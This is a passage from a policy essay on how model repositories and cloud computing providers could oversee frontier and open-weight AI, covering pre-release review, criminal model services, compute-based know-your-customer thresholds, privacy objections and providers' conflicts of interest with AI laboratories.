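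Few people own 18 such chips, so most users would rent them or pay a company to run the model. This gives cloud providers some of the influence that the repository has lost, but they have trouble using it. Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot cut off a particular model without looking at its customers' code or data, which providers promise not to do. An inference provider can refuse particular requests, as OctoML did with Civitai's, but an attacker can rent bare machines instead. Someone who spends $1,000 to attack Firefox would look to the cloud provider like any other small customer.

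### What a repository could do before release

The best opportunity comes before the first download. Moonshot began to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that day. For 12 days, outsiders could test the model on Moonshot's servers while the company could still change it or keep the file. A repository could insist on such a period for the most capable models:

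1. The developer submits the file privately, with its own test results for cyber and biological abilities.
2. Independent specialists repeat the tests. They also train the model a little further to see how easily a user could remove its safeguards.
3. The repository publishes the file, refuses it, or first releases it to approved researchers.

Moonshot did part of this work itself. Maier reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. The reduction is much less useful if a user can reverse it with a few days of extra training, so the second step matters most.

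A repository could judge the danger of an open-weight model partly from closed models with similar abilities, which have usually been on sale for months. OpenAI's "critical" rating of Astra in September is a useful warning. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, one should match Astra around March or April 2027. A repository could decide over the winter how it will respond, and it could ask OpenAI which tests led to the rating.

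It is more doubtful that refusing to host a model would stop it from spreading. A large developer such as Moonshot can put the file on its own website, and people can then copy it anywhere. Even hobbyists' models soon reappeared on Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. A review would probably work better as a condition that developers accept to reach a large audience than as a way to stop a developer determined to publish. It could also catch modified versions with the safeguards removed, since their makers are less likely to have their own servers.

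A repository that held dangerous models for review would also have to protect them. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to think carefully about where to store such files. It may be better to leave them with the developer and send the testers there.

### Criminal services

A criminal might take an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and sell access to people who write fraudulent emails or malicious software. Intermediaries can do more about this than about the other three situations because the business, like a nudify service, has to let customers find it. An investigator who finds it can send the host a link, and the host can judge the danger from the sales page without testing the model.

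Closing a service may only interrupt it, since nudify operators and their customers have readily moved elsewhere. An interruption still helps when the harm consists of thousands of separate frauds, because a month offline means fewer victims that month. It helps much less with the worst risks, such as a service giving a customer decisive help with a biological weapon, because closing the service after even one such sale is too late.

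A hosting provider's records can help investigators after an incident, which Heim and colleagues list among the main reasons for computing providers to keep track of who rented what. But a criminal can rent machines with a false name and a stolen card, so the records' usefulness depends on how well the provider checked the customer's identity.

### The case for computing providers

So far, cloud providers have done only slightly better than card networks at addressing frontier risks, but their role in training puts them in a much stronger position to do so. Building a frontier model now requires an enormous number of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and only a limited number of companies can supply them. A cloud provider is therefore involved before the model exists, while a payment company learns about an AI product when it goes on sale.

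*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that rented computing is easier to control than exported hardware. A provider can limit how much computing a customer rents and cut off access at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip or decide how the buyer uses it.

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require providers to check the identity of customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power. Providers would also look for fraud, keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then order providers to refuse service to those customers. Egan and Heim would define the threshold as a total number of calculations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into calculations. The government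 would revise the threshold regularly as training methods became more efficient.

Heim and colleagues later examined how much a provider could check in practice. They interviewed six commercial providers and reviewed the information such companies already collect.

| What the provider can record | What it indicates | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Who is renting | Often, with false details |
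| Number of chips and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or everyday use | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and training data | What the model is learning | The provider does not normally look |

The second row supports a simple calculation:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

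President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for one training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed. That looks somewhat high. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so at 34 percent of that speed, roughly 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in 90 days. Very few customers rent even 38,000 chips, and a provider can identify them from its invoices.

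The order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At the same rate per chip, that means 100,000 H100s, so a cluster could be large enough to train a reportable model without being reportable itself. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold would miss some such clusters.

### Checking what a customer is doing

A customer with 40,000 chips might be training one large model or a hundred small ones. To tell the difference, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list which of its hardware could train a frontier model, then record how known jobs behave on it. A large training run tends to keep its chips steadily busy and to exchange little data with the outside world. The provider would ask each relevant customer to declare its activity, compare the declaration with the observed pattern, and investigate any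 mismatch.

Software can classify computing jobs fairly well under laboratory conditions. One system that Heim and colleagues cite identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model was running. They expect lower accuracy on customers' jobs, which are more varied, and warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. If a provider wrongly flagged 50 of every 1,000 harmless jobs, it would either send the regulator too many false reports to handle or have to investigate every flagged job itself.

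A developer could also try to evade the threshold by splitting a training run among providers. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and a new model needs 10^27, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below the threshold. Each provider would need a large cluster to spare, and the developer would have to move the partly trained model among them. Heim and colleagues think this would be very hard to do unnoticed. They also want providers to record how fast a customer is computing, since a very high rate can reveal part of a large run even when the customer's total stays low.

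On this evidence, a computing provider can see a large training run and usually has weeks to stop it. Refusing service works if the customer has no other provider. Providers are less able to judge whether a run is dangerous, because the number of operations measures its size, which is only a rough guide to danger. Without looking at confidential material, a provider cannot currently confirm what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a safety test.

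Some new chips may help because they contain a sealed area that can certify that a particular program ran, without revealing the program's data to the provider. Heim and colleagues describe how a developer might use this to prove that it ran a required test, but note that nobody has fully validated the technique in commercial use.

Thresholds also suit initial training better than later improvements. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3 mainly in having had more training. A rule that counted only new computing could fail to capture a large improvement to an older model.

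### American rules and the privacy objection

The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the basis for the reports on large models, but the identity checks also rested on a 2021 order about foreign hackers.

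The proposal would have left large gaps even if Commerce had adopted it in full. It did not cover American customers, whose models can be just as dangerous. The department could have made providers restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have barred companies in China from using export-controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because it could push Chinese developers towards suppliers that the US government cannot observe. They would rather keep these customers on American cloud services, identify them and limit what they can rent. But these customers would still get computing power, so this approach depends on the government noticing a dangerous project in time.

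The main objection to customer checks is privacy. Businesses keep trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, and a provider that monitors its customers for one government may have to monitor them for other purposes. Foreign customers have reason to worry. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work when directed.

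Their answer is to check only customers large enough to train a frontier model. These are mostly corporations, and a provider can learn the size of their jobs from billing records without opening any files. This is a good answer for large training runs, but not for the $1,000 attack on Firefox or a criminal who rents a few machines. To catch those, a provider would have to watch ordinary customers closely, and the privacy objection would then apply in full.

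### When the cloud provider owns part of the laboratory

A cloud provider may have strong reasons not to refuse service to a laboratory, even when it has the information and power to do so. Large cloud companies supply the leading laboratories, invest in them and develop competing models. When Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024, Microsoft had close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon did to Anthropic, which also had a partnership with Google Cloud. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into such arrangements two months earlier. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 percent of OpenAI and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

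Mastercard's $200,000 charge leads banks to drop risky merchants quickly. No card network can impose such a charge on a cloud company, and even if one could, $200,000 would be less than a millionth of OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft.

Amazon also competes with Anthropic, which makes its motives harder to judge. It released the weights of its own model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was the best American open-weight model, though it was 177 days behind the closed models. If Amazon refused to supply Anthropic on safety grounds, Anthropic could reasonably ask whether Amazon wanted to weaken a competitor. Outsiders could ask whether Amazon was protecting its investment if it kept supplying Anthropic after a serious warning. Amazon would have trouble proving its motives in either case, even if they were sincere.

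There seems to be no public case of a large cloud provider refusing to serve a frontier developer on safety grounds. OctoML's break with Civitai comes closer than most, but it involved abusive images and a much smaller customer. Providers may still take such risks seriously, since they could raise concerns privately, and perhaps no laboratory has yet done anything that would justify a refusal.

Cloud companies acknowledge the risk in public. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft joined OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies in a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories urged organisations to strengthen their defences. Giving that advice costs a cloud company far less than turning away an AI laboratory, and it may even bring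 in business because cloud companies sell security services.

Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a laboratory with shared interests have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and that the problem is worse when a company such as Google trains models in its own data centres, with no outside supplier. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections and limits on the closest partnerships. They also raise the possibility of licensing providers, so that a company that hid a reportable training run could lose its right to operate or its access to advanced chips, which would give it a reason to report. The government would still have to decide which training runs were too dangerous to allow, because a provider's billing records are not enough to determine that.
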